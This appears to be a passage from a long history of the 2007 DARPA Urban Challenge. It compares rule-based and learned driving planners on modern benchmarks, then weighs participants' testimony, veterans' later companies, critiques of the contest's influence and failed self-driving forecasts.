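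When a planner combines learning with hand-written rules, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the result. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a study of learned planners, therefore leaves out entries that rely heavily on rule-based corrections.

In July 2026, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues reported in *TerraZero* that a single trained network had ranked first on both Val14 and InterPlan, to their knowledge the first fully learned planner to do so. They trained it by self-play on real maps, to which their simulator added construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. The network drives without a backup planner. Hand-written rules still shaped its training, because the simulator checked for collisions, wrong-way driving and other violations and reduced the reward for each.

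Val14 can no longer separate the best planners well. Mosaic led Gigaflow by 0.4 points in reactive traffic, which a planner would gain by turning about four of the 1,118 scenarios from complete failures into perfect drives. Faults in the test also cause many of the remaining failures. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 of Gigaflow's collisions and found nine unavoidable, for example because another road user appeared inside the car. Le Large and colleagues judged that no planner could have avoided ten of Mosaic's 16 collisions.

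### Traffic that does not behave like people

Dauner and colleagues pointed out that neither kind of nuPlan traffic is realistic. Replayed vehicles don't react to the car under test, so they can drive into it if it brakes earlier than the human did. IDM vehicles react, but they stay in the centre of their lanes and are too passive. PDM-Closed might also benefit from driving among vehicles that use the same formula. But that can't be the main reason for its success, because it did equally well among replayed human traffic.

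*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM vehicles nearest the car with ones controlled by a model trained on recorded traffic. The new vehicles scored 0.99 on a measure of variety, the same as real ones, while IDM vehicles scored 0.84. Peng and colleagues found that this traffic showed the advantages of learned planners in complex interactions more clearly. But it may also favour learned planners unfairly, since those trained by imitation learn from the same kind of recordings as the traffic model.

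Gigaflow's planner, trained by self-play, averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but only in its own simulator, where it drove among copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners trained by self-play can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) followed a similar approach with other software and did not match Gigaflow's performance.

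A little human data may help planners avoid collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), planners trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9 percent of tests with IDM traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8 percent. Planners trained on 10,000 maps with no human data caused collisions in only 3.2 percent.

### Too few rare events

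Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a planner can score well on Val14 and still fail in unusual situations. PDM-Closed scores 92 on Val14 but only 41 on InterPlan, partly because it can move only a metre from the centre line and stops if all its candidate trajectories are unsafe. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that such tests partly measure the limits of PDM-Closed's design, and presents a rule-based planner that can replan its route and does significantly better.

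Learned planners do not always do better in unusual scenes, either. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tested planners in work zones reconstructed from dashcam videos. A learned planner with a rule-based safety mechanism came first. PDM-Closed was not far behind, and in non-reactive traffic it beat every purely learned planner by 20 to 35 points. The comparison did not include the planners trained by self-play.

### Planning with imperfect perception

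Rule-based planners might do well on nuPlan only because they receive perfect information. Look tested this with UniAD, which detects objects, predicts their movements and plans a path in one chain of trained modules. Look kept UniAD's perception and predictions but replaced its planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn. The resulting systems drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from recordings of real streets and adds other cars.

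Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's own, and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. It combined hybrid A\*, the search method Junior used in car parks, with an optimiser that adjusted the path and speed. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's planner did so in 31.

The gain was largest in the scenarios where both planners drove at about the same speed, so extra caution doesn't explain it. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so UniAD's planner caused those crashes. In another 131 runs both planners hit a car, and the experiment can't show whether perception or planning was the cause.

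The textbook planner gained nothing against cars that steered straight at it, because it relied on UniAD's predictions, which did not include such behaviour. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, about three points above the best textbook planner. Look's result therefore shows that old methods can cope with imperfect perception, but not that they beat the best learned systems.

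### Scores that reward a particular style

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for planners that work from sensor data, tries to improve on plain open-loop testing. It simulates a four-second path through recorded traffic and, in its first version, calculates

score = no collision × stays on road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12,

where each term lies between 0 and 1. A safe, comfortable path with a progress value of 0.6 scores 0.83, and one that causes a crash with another vehicle scores 0.

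NAVSIM's scoring formula comes from the PDM planner. *MomADv2* (2026) explains that NAVSIM also measures a planner's progress as a fraction of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve, capped at 1, so a planner earns nothing extra for safely getting further. Learned planners still lead the benchmark. *Driving on Registers* (January 2026) reported that its camera-based planner, DrivoR, had the best results on NAVSIM's first version and was close to human level. DrivoR's training used the benchmark's scoring weights, so hand-written scoring influenced this learned planner too.

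Bench2Drive tests the whole drive in closed loop, on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Wang and colleagues found that eight planners ranked in nearly the same order on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive (a rank correlation of 0.90). One exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly, which is doubtful because the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison counts slow driving separately.

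A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, has the highest Bench2Drive score, 97.02, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026). The best learned planner in Wang and colleagues' list, SparseDriveV2, scores 89.15. The comparison is unfair because PDM-Lite receives exact positions, while the learned planners work from sensor data. Jaeger and colleagues add that PDM-Lite knows which type of test scenario is coming and has special rules for some types. They regard it mainly as a way to produce examples for learned planners to imitate.

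Bench2Drive's comfort score is also flawed. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the score mostly measured how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97. Measuring comfort by distance driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

A planner tuned to one benchmark can exploit its peculiarities. For example, nuPlan does not penalize running a red light, but CARLA penalizes it nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. Gigaflow's results are the best answer to this criticism, because the same trained network beat the previous best results on nuPlan, CARLA and a third benchmark, Waymax, without training on any of them.

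### What this says about the 2007 approach

The experiments support the way Boss planned its path along a road. Sixteen years later, a planner that scored a few candidate paths around the lane centre could still beat learned planners, and a search method from Junior improved on a learned planner that worked with imperfect perception.

The experiments also confirm that simple predictions fail when a driver does something unexpected, as they did in the race. Look's planner could not handle cars that swerved towards its vehicle, just as Talos's formula did not allow for a stopped car setting off again.

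These comparisons leave much of Boss's software untested. A nuPlan scenario ends after 15 seconds, while Boss could wait 90 seconds without progress before starting a recovery. PDM-Closed has no equivalent of Boss's recovery system, so its scores can't show whether a learned planner would have handled the 17 problems that Boss recovered from in the final.

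## What participants and historians say the contest achieved

The evidence on whether the Urban Challenge changed the history of driverless cars is mostly testimony, and much of it comes from people who organised the contest, won it or later built companies on the technology. Researchers can use simulations to compare planners, but not to determine whether the contest had this effect.

### How reliable the memories are

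Some of the testimony conflicts with what the teams wrote soon after the race. Tony Tether, who ran DARPA during the contest, told a Bloomberg reporter at the Boss team's tenth-anniversary reunion that he recalled dummies walking in front of the vehicles, which had to recognise a person and stop (reprinted in New Equipment Digest, 2017). But Urmson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the contest had no pedestrians, and Boss's software had no category for a person.

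Tether, who watched the event as DARPA's director, also remembered Boss making a three-point turn and getting out of a traffic jam "better than most humans would". He may have been praising one of Boss's two mistaken U-turns, made when its software misclassified an empty lane as blocked by traffic.

Accounts differ on which race mattered most. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team that won in 2005, called that race "truly the birth moment of the modern self-driving car" in Smithsonian magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology*. *Tartan Racing Team Celebrates 10th Anniversary of Victory* (Spice, 2017), a news article from Carnegie Mellon, which won in 2007, dates the dawn of self-driving vehicles to the Urban Challenge. Laser Focus World's *An oral history of the DARPA Grand Challenge* (2017) calls the 2004 race the first big push towards a fully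 autonomous vehicle.

### Where the people went

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, flew in to watch the 2007 final, and in 2009 he told Thrun to build a team for a self-driving car project. According to New Equipment Digest, Thrun's first hires were all Urban Challenge alumni: Mike Montemerlo, Chris Urmson, Anthony Levandowski, Dirk Haehnel and Dmitri Dolgov.

Several veterans later started companies. Fortune (2017) interviewed Urmson about founding Aurora with two partners, including Drew Bagnell, who had also worked on Boss. The Star's *Self-driving car firms rooted in US government competition* (2019) reports that Bryan Salesky founded Argo AI with Peter Rander, another Carnegie Mellon roboticist, and raised money from Ford and Volkswagen. Shift Magazine (2019) published a "family tree" of such firms.

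| Person | Part in the 2007 contest | Later work | Source for the later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Thrun | A leader of Stanford's team | Started Google's project in 2009 | New Equipment Digest |
| Mike Montemerlo | Stanford's team | Google, then Waymo | Smithsonian magazine |
| Chris Urmson | Led Boss's development | Google, then co-founded Aurora | Fortune |
| Bryan Salesky | Boss's software lead | Google, then co-founded Argo AI | New Equipment Digest |
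| Dave Ferguson | Boss's planning lead | Co-founded Nuro, which develops delivery vehicles | Shift Magazine |
| Jesse Levinson | Wrote algorithms for Junior | Co-founded Zoox in 2014 | New Equipment Digest |

These paths were not always direct. By the summer of 2009 Ferguson was working for Two Sigma, an investment firm. Levandowski's best-documented entry was a driverless motorcycle in an earlier race, in 2004, which Levandowski describes to a lawyer in IEEE Spectrum's *GhostRider the Self-Driving Motorbike That Launched Anthony Levandowski*. Two seconds after the start, the motorcycle fell over because Levandowski had forgotten to switch on a stabiliser, according to *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog, Brad Ideas. According to New Equipment Digest, Levandowski was on Stanford's team in 2007. Levandowski went from Google to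 a trucking start-up that Uber bought, and in 2017 Waymo sued Uber over alleged theft of trade secrets.

Retellings sometimes misstate the contest's links to self-driving companies. An October 2025 retrospective in R&D World credits Carnegie Mellon alumni with helping to start Zoox, although its co-founder Jesse Levinson came from Stanford's team. Torc, which built Odin with Virginia Tech, was already a company when it entered. The firm says in *10 Years DARPA Urban Challenge Team Victor Tango Still Works Together* (2017) that the contest launched its success in mining and defence, and that most of the team's engineers still worked there.

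A contest veteran's involvement in a company does not show that the company succeeded. In *Challenges as catalysts*, Hind, van der Vlist and Kanderske (2024) describe Ford as a former backer of Argo AI and note that Aurora had turned to self-driving trucks.

The best-documented hardware link to later self-driving cars is the Velodyne lidar, which David Hall developed after the 2004 race. McBride and colleagues recall that the Ford-led IVS team thought it "revolutionary" but hesitated to depend on it because nobody had tested it in the field, which the contest then did. Urmson (2015), in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, names dense lidar as one of the main technical advances of 2007 and stresses the value of detailed maps, both of which Google's cars also used. Urmson was working on those cars at the time, but the contest teams' 2008 papers also show how much the teams relied on lidar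 and maps.

### The claim that the contest founded an industry

Tether compares the two desert races to the Wright brothers' first flights and the Urban Challenge to Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris, which convinced people that aviation could be a business. He says that once DARPA had shown that driverless cars were possible, "the Google people came in with the money".

The make-up of Google's first team and the state of the car industry both support this account. General Motors, the main sponsor of the winning team, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009. Larry Burns, GM's head of research and planning in 2007, recalls that the industry's chief executives expected the technology to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Burns thinks Google's founders brought it forward by at least a decade.

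Burns, by then a consultant to Waymo, credits Google rather than DARPA. Google might have hired the same roboticists without a race, since they were already prominent in a small field. But the contest showed which of them could build a complete vehicle by a deadline, and it let Page see the results in person.

Family trees can also mislead, because their makers start with known companies and look for a connection to DARPA. A fair test would include companies without one, as well as the many contestants who left the field. By late 2017 more than 40 companies had permits to test driverless cars in California, and Waymo had at least eight employees who had taken part in DARPA's races. New Equipment Digest compares the contest's budget of about $30 million with an estimate of $100 billion for the market in driverless technology. The comparison doesn't measure DARPA's return, because companies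 spent far more than DARPA did in the years between. In its 2014 retrospective, DARPA conceded that the effects of its races are not easy to quantify.

The hiring record is good evidence that the races shaped Google's team, but much weaker evidence that the industry would not have existed without the races.

### Road trials before the races

In a competing history, the contest was a late step in work that began decades earlier. In the 1980s DARPA funded the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds in an early demonstration, an average of about 3.5 km/h. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon, one of the project's contractors, began developing its own vehicle, Navlab. Martial Hebert, who worked on Navlab in the 1980s, later joined the Boss team.

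In Germany, Ernst Dickmanns built cars that steered by camera. In 1995 one of them, VaMP, drove from Munich to Denmark and back, more than 1,600 km, mostly by itself. The same year, a Navlab car used a lane-following program called RALPH to steer itself for about 98 percent of a 2,800-mile trip across the United States while people worked the pedals. Urmson (2015) writes that elements of this technology were later used in lane-keeping and collision-warning systems in ordinary cars. WIPO (2019), the UN's intellectual property agency, calls the innovations of the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s the "building blocks" of modern autonomous vehicles.

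These trips were far longer than Boss's drive in the final, so Thrun exaggerated when he told Smithsonian magazine that earlier efforts had led nowhere. In the same article, Montemerlo makes the narrower claim that much of the earlier research concerned automated highways. Motorways have no four-way stops or oncoming traffic in a car's lanes, and in these trials a person sat ready to take over. The 2007 vehicles had nobody inside and had to handle junctions, parking and blocked roads.

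The earlier work had also slowed. Urmson writes that after a successful demonstration of automated highways in 1997, research money moved to military projects and carmakers concentrated on driver assistance. So although many of the methods came from that earlier work, it does not explain why so many people were building complete driverless cars by 2007.

### Whether the contest steered the field the wrong way

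Some critics think the contest's influence was partly harmful. One argument is that it tied the field to lidar, detailed maps and hand-written rules, and so delayed learned driving. Carnegie Mellon's ALVINN had already steered with a neural network in 1989. The races rewarded whatever worked within about 18 months, Google hired the people who had made it work, and other companies copied them. Shift Magazine calls Boss's architecture "a blueprint for dozens of companies".

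In CASTAC's *What Drives Research in Self-driving Cars* (2014), the ethnographer Göde Both describes fieldwork with a university group that was building a driverless car, and concludes that DARPA had enlarged a marginal research community and steered it in a particular direction. The article's second part reports Both's surprise that the group made so little use of machine learning, although it belonged to an artificial intelligence department.

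Machine learning also had a role in the contests. In *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge*, Thrun says that Stanley, Stanford's 2005 winner, "massively relied on machine learning" to interpret sensor data and control the car. Urmson (2015) thinks Stanford's victory strengthened the case for machine learning, and reports that Google was by then using it to predict what other road users would do. The Boss team itself recommended machine learning for many of the problems it had left unsolved.

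Timing is another reason to doubt that the contest delayed learned driving by much. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, dates the great improvement in neural networks to after 2008, when researchers had faster graphics processors and large labelled datasets. In 2007 a team that relied on a network to handle four-way stops would probably have lost. The contest had a more lasting influence on sensors and maps, but companies may have kept using the same sensors and maps because they worked. Tesla chose to do without lidar and detailed maps, so not every company followed the contest's example.

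Another criticism concerns the contest's military purpose. From the 1950s through the 1990s, engineers generally assumed that self-driving cars would communicate with specially equipped highways. An army can't count on such equipment in enemy territory, so DARPA wanted vehicles that needed no help from the road. Steven Shladover, a researcher on automated highways, argued in 2009 that military and civilian needs were "strikingly different" and doubted that technology designed for one would suit the other. Stilgoe adds that the contest may therefore have pushed civilian research in a counterproductive direction.

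The 2007 race offers some support for this view, because after Talos and Skynet collided, their teams proposed that vehicles should broadcast their intentions by radio. However, Waymo's cars now carry passengers on ordinary streets, and no city had to rebuild its roads first. This is strong evidence that the approach DARPA chose can work for civilians, but it does not show that equipped roads would have been slower, more expensive or less safe.

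### Forecasts and what became of them

Another criticism is that the contest encouraged people to expect driverless cars too soon. Forecasts about them were unreliable long before 2007. Stilgoe cites the historian Jameson Wetmore, who found that self-driving vehicles had been "only 20 years away" for more than 60 years of the twentieth century.

| Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
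|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2000 (a goal) | One-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 | Missed |
| National Research Council, 2002 | The 2015 goal was not achievable | Correct |
| McBride and colleagues, 2008 | No mass-produced driverless cars by model year 2015, but steady growth in driver assistance | Correct |
| Car industry chiefs around 2007, as Burns recalled | Driverless technology between 2030 and 2040 | Too late for taxis, still open for private cars |
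| Chris Urmson, before late 2017 | Self-driving cars before Urmson's son could get a licence, in about 2019 | A public driverless taxi service opened in one city in 2020 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A hands-free drive from New York to Los Angeles within a year | Missed |
| Carlos Ghosn of Renault-Nissan, 2016 | Self-driving cars by the end of the decade | Missed |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous vehicles as early as 2021 | Missed |
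| Mark Fields of Ford, 2017 | Cars without pedals or a steering wheel by 2021, in set areas | Missed |
| Bryan Salesky, 2017 | Self-driving vehicles would not be commonplace within a few years | Correct |

The forecasts by Musk, Ghosn, Zimmer and Fields come from Quartz's *The inevitable future of self-driving cars isn't what you think* (2019), which found that none was on schedule.

In 2014, a year before the deadline for the military goal, DARPA could cite projects such as Oshkosh's TerraMax for the Marine Corps, but no fleet close to the target. About ten years later, the agency was still running a programme to make vehicles drive off-road without maps. An army officer told Smithsonian magazine that driverless vehicles could cut the number of people in a convoy by half or more, but this has not yet been achieved.

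Contest veterans made fewer of the bad forecasts than one might expect. The executives who named dates for Tesla, Renault-Nissan, Lyft and Ford had not led teams in 2007. Stilgoe notes that companies whose investors expect results within a few years almost have to exaggerate. McBride and colleagues used the contest's failure rate to argue against the forecasts for 2015. Their employers, including Ford, sold conventional cars, but the calculation was sound and the conclusion proved right.

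Still, the races probably encouraged optimism. Both found that researchers took the progress from no finishers in 2004 to six in 2007 as proof that autonomous vehicles would eventually handle everyday driving. Urmson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the question was "no longer if vehicles will become autonomous" but when. Their claim has held up, though it was safer than the executives' claims because it gave no date.

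Extrapolating from three races was a mistake because the remaining work was of a different kind. Urmson said in 2017 that making something that mostly works is comparatively easy, but making it work all the time in every condition is very hard. In 2016, as head of Google's project, he had said that the wait for self-driving cars might be three years or thirty, and was "a bit of both". That was a fair description of a service that would open in one city and take years to spread.

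### What scholars say a race can prove

Researchers who study technology have long distrusted demonstrations. Stilgoe quotes roboticists who called them "doomed to succeed", because the company that stages one chooses the conditions and decides what to publish. In 2015 the supplier Delphi sent a car 3,400 miles from San Francisco to New York and reported that it had driven itself 99 percent of the time. The other 1 percent may have included all the difficult moments.

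Stilgoe calls the DARPA races "genuine public experiments". The teams in the Urban Challenge did not choose the course, rivals supplied some of the traffic, and five of the eleven finalists failed in front of spectators. But DARPA had more control over the event than that phrase suggests, since it chose the finalists and could pause any vehicle.

DARPA had seen demonstrations distort research before. Hind and colleagues recount that the Autonomous Land Vehicle's contractors were under pressure to stage public shows, which took time from the harder job of combining vision and planning. DARPA ended the project in 1988 amid complaints of a "demo-driven" culture. The pressure persisted in the Urban Challenge, where some teams built temporary systems just to pass DARPA's site visit, but such systems were unlikely to survive the final test.

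Hind and colleagues argue that contests have since become a standard way of organising AI research. Since 2020, Waymo has run contests in which outside teams compete on narrow problems, such as detecting objects, using data the company has collected and labelled. Every entrant works from the same data, so the scores are a better measure of the methods than the order of finish was in 2007. But these contests don't test whether a complete car can drive. They also help Waymo by directing outside researchers to problems it wants solved.

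Holding the contest on a closed base also left out the public. Marres (2020), in *Co-existence or displacement*, asks whether trials of intelligent vehicles on British streets test society as well as the machines. The Urban Challenge could not test society, because everyone on the course had agreed to be there. Stayton (2015), in *Driverless Dreams*, finds that automation depends on people far more than words such as "driverless" imply. In 2007 those people included the engineers who corrected the maps and the officials who paused the vehicles. Today they include Waymo's remote assistants.

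### The history nobody can observe

People for whom the races led to nothing further have left few accounts. One exception is DRIVEN's *Autopilots Documentary And The 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge*, a twenty-year retrospective by Paul Perrone, who led a small, self-funded team from Virginia that built a driverless dune buggy. It also presents the 2005 race as the start of the modern era, so that view is not confined to the winners' memoirs. But Perrone was promoting a documentary about the race, which gave him his own reason to stress its importance.

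In 2005 Carnegie Mellon's H1ghlander lost engine power and finished behind Stanley. In 2017 its builders traced the probable cause to a damaged fuel-injection controller. Templeton has considered what would have happened if the engine had worked properly. H1ghlander might have won, and Thrun would have been less famous. But Google hired Urmson, who had led work on H1ghlander, as well as Thrun, and Templeton thinks the company would have been closer to Stanford anyway. On this view, which team won mattered less than the existence of a group of experienced people to hire.

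Nobody can observe how the field would have developed without the contests. The closest evidence is the period from 1997 to 2003, when research on automated road driving in the United States faded. That suggests the races revived it, but sensors and computers were also improving, and Google or a carmaker might have started a project a few years later without them. Burns's estimate of "at least a decade" is one person's guess about the effect of Google's money, and nobody has produced a similar figure for the race.
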